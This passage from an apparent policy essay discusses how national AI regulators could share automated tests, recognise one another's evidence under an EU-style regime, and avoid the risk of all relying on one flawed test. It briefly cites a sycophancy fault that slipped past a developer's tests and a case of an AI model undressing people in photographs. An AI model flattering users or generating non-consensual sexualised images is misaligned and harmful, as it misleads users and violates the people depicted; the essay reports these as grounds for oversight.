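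To keep up with frequent updates, the members could maintain a common set of automated tests and rerun them after each update. The tests would catch known faults that return, but they could all miss a new kind of fault, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy.

**Recognizing each other's findings** would save countries the most work. Under the European Union regulation, a consumer authority may use evidence from another member state just as it would use evidence it collected itself. In AI cases, this would work best for facts. Suppose British officials asked Grok 100 times to undress the person in a photograph, and it did so 80 times. Malaysia could use that result in an obscenity case and Canada in a personal data case, and neither would have to accept Britain's view of the law.

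Relying on one shared test is dangerous because all fifty regulators that use it would share its mistakes. Other countries trusted the American aviation authority's judgment of the Boeing 737 MAX until the second crash. An unreliable AI test could likewise lead fifty governments to leave a dangerous model in use, or to block a good one that their clinics needed. The EU allows authorities to use one another's evidence without requiring it, and an international agreement should probably do the same. Members could also ask two or three countries to repeat any test that many others planned to act on.

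Regulators who trust one another could do much of this informally, with the main exception of sharing confidential evidence. The 61 data protection authorities that issued a joint statement after the Grok images gained no new right to see one another's files. The EU's consumer authorities may share what they have learned under the regulation with a country outside the Union only if the EU has an assistance agreement with that country and the authority that supplied the information approves. The regulation allows the EU to make such agreements, which can also cover exchanges of staff. Kenya or Brazil could therefore negotiate one without waiting for the United States, though it would give them only the evidence that European officials had obtained from the company.
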